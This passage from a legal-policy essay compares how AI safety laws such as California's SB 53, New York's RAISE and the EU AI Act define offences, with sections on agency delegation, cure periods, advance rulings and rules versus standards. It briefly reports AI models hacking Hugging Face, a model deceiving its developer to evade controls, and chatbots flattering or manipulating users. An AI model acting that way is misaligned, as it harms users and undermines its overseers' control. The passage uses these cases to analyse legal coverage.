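If breaking an agency's rules carried a prison sentence, Congress might have to give the agency more guidance. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a drug case, the Supreme Court left that question open because the law before it was specific enough either way. State constitutions govern how much state legislatures may delegate, so *Consumers' Research* doesn't determine how much New York's legislature may leave to its regulator.

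The EU's limit is stricter on paper. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the legislature authorise the Commission to supplement a law, but the "essential elements" must stay in the law itself. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrolling the EU's sea borders because they let border guards stop, search and seize ships. The Court reasoned that powers affecting people's rights so seriously involved political choices that only the legislature could make.

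By the same reasoning, the Commission could set how many tests a developer must run, but it probably couldn't decide whether AI systems should discuss assisted dying. The standards and codes under the AI Act avoid part of this problem because they are not binding law, but that also makes them less useful for defining an offence.

### Warnings and advance rulings

A legislature could also keep a broad duty but soften its enforcement with a notice-and-cure period, which requires the regulator to warn a developer and give it time to fix the problem before imposing a fine. Ball's draft has a similar but narrower provision, under which a developer that has substantially complied in good faith isn't liable for minor or technical defects that it corrects within 30 days of discovering them. The penalty sections of SB 53 and RAISE contain no notice-and-cure period.

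A warning would tell the developer of the flattering chatbot what the regulator objects to, so the developer could retrain the system before risking any money. But the regulator would still choose the standard, so a warning would give notice without preventing arbitrary enforcement. It would also do nothing for the 60 people killed with the nerve agent. A sensible law would allow a cure period only when nobody has suffered serious harm.

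Advance rulings let a company ask whether an act is legal before doing it. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, a company can describe a planned deal to the US Justice Department, which must answer within 30 days. If the department approves, courts presume that the deal is lawful. The department has issued only a few dozen such opinions, perhaps because companies don't like describing doubtful deals to prosecutors. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, offered similar protection in supervised trials called regulatory sandboxes, where authorities couldn't fine a developer that followed their guidance in good faith.

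A developer could usefully ask an official whether a safeguard against hacking is good enough. It would be much more awkward to ask whether its system may refuse to discuss assisted dying. The answer would be clear, but the official would have made up the rule, and in the US the procedure would look like asking the government for permission to speak.

### What precision costs

Precise laws are easier to game. A developer can stay just below a computing threshold, for example, or delay the start of a reporting deadline. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time. New York closes this gap with a vaguer term, starting its 72-hour deadline once the developer knows enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened.

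Precise laws also become outdated. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, dangerous models will fall below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to SB 53's main definitions, but the legislature has to pass them. Didech's bill would have let the attorney general update similar definitions by rule, which is faster but leaves more of the law to an official.

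Finally, precise laws leave gaps. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack that injured nobody would probably count only if it caused catastrophic damage, or if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, said the law should go further. An expert told Fortune that a stricter law might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

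The five redrafts leave different gaps:

| Redraft | Mass killing | Flattery | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden behaviours | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Knowledge of a listed danger | Covered if the developer knew | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reasonable care against catastrophe | Covered if the developer was careless | Not covered | Not covered |
| Published plan | Covered if the developer broke its plan | Covered if the plan promised honest advice | Covered if the plan promised an answer |
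| Agency rules | Covered if a rule addressed it | Probably outside the agency's power | Outside the agency's power |

Leaving out the refusal is an advantage, since the state has no agreed standard for judging it, but leaving out the flattery is a loss, because the restaurant owner lost his house. Schuett recommends defining the scope of AI laws by the specific risks policy makers want to reduce. The legislature could do this for flattery in a separate law, perhaps one that bans AI systems from giving financial advice that contradicts figures the user has supplied. That law would cover the restaurant owner but not a lonely user whom the chatbot persuades to drop his friends.

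### Can an open standard guide people?

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule takes more work to write than a standard, because the legislature has to work out the answer in advance. A standard takes more work to apply, because every company and court has to work out the answer again. Rules are therefore better for situations that come up often, and standards for rare and varied ones. This suggests using a rule for stolen passwords, which AI agents may encounter every day, and a standard of reasonable care for catastrophes.

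Some philosophers would object that this treats vagueness only as a way to save effort in drafting. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011) that a standard can guide people well by making them think. A law requiring drivers to travel at a reasonable speed directs them to consider the weather, the traffic and the road, even though it sets no numerical limit. On this view, a developer told to respect human values would at least have to ask whom its system might hurt, which a company following a checklist might never do.

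Timothy Endicott adds in *The Value of Vagueness* (2005) that precision can itself be arbitrary. One of his examples is the crime of child neglect. A law could instead set an exact age below which parents may not leave a child alone, but that rule would punish some careful parents and miss some negligent ones.

Both arguments are convincing about "reasonable" and "neglect", and they are a good reason not to replace every standard with a number. They are less convincing about "human values". A driver and a judge both want to avoid crashes, so they can reason from the same facts towards the same aim. But two people can think carefully about assisted dying and reach opposite conclusions, and more thinking may not bring them closer. A penalty makes this worse, because a developer that thought honestly and reached the "wrong" conclusion would pay the same fine as one that never thought about it.

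A legislature can include a broad standard as guidance and attach penalties only to narrower requirements. California did this in SB 53. The law's opening findings state that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but its penalties apply only to specific failures, such as not publishing a framework or not following it. Courts must also interpret SB 53 liberally, in line with its purposes. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a judge could use the finding on due care to choose between two readings of an ambiguous framework, but couldn't fine a company for a lack of due care alone.
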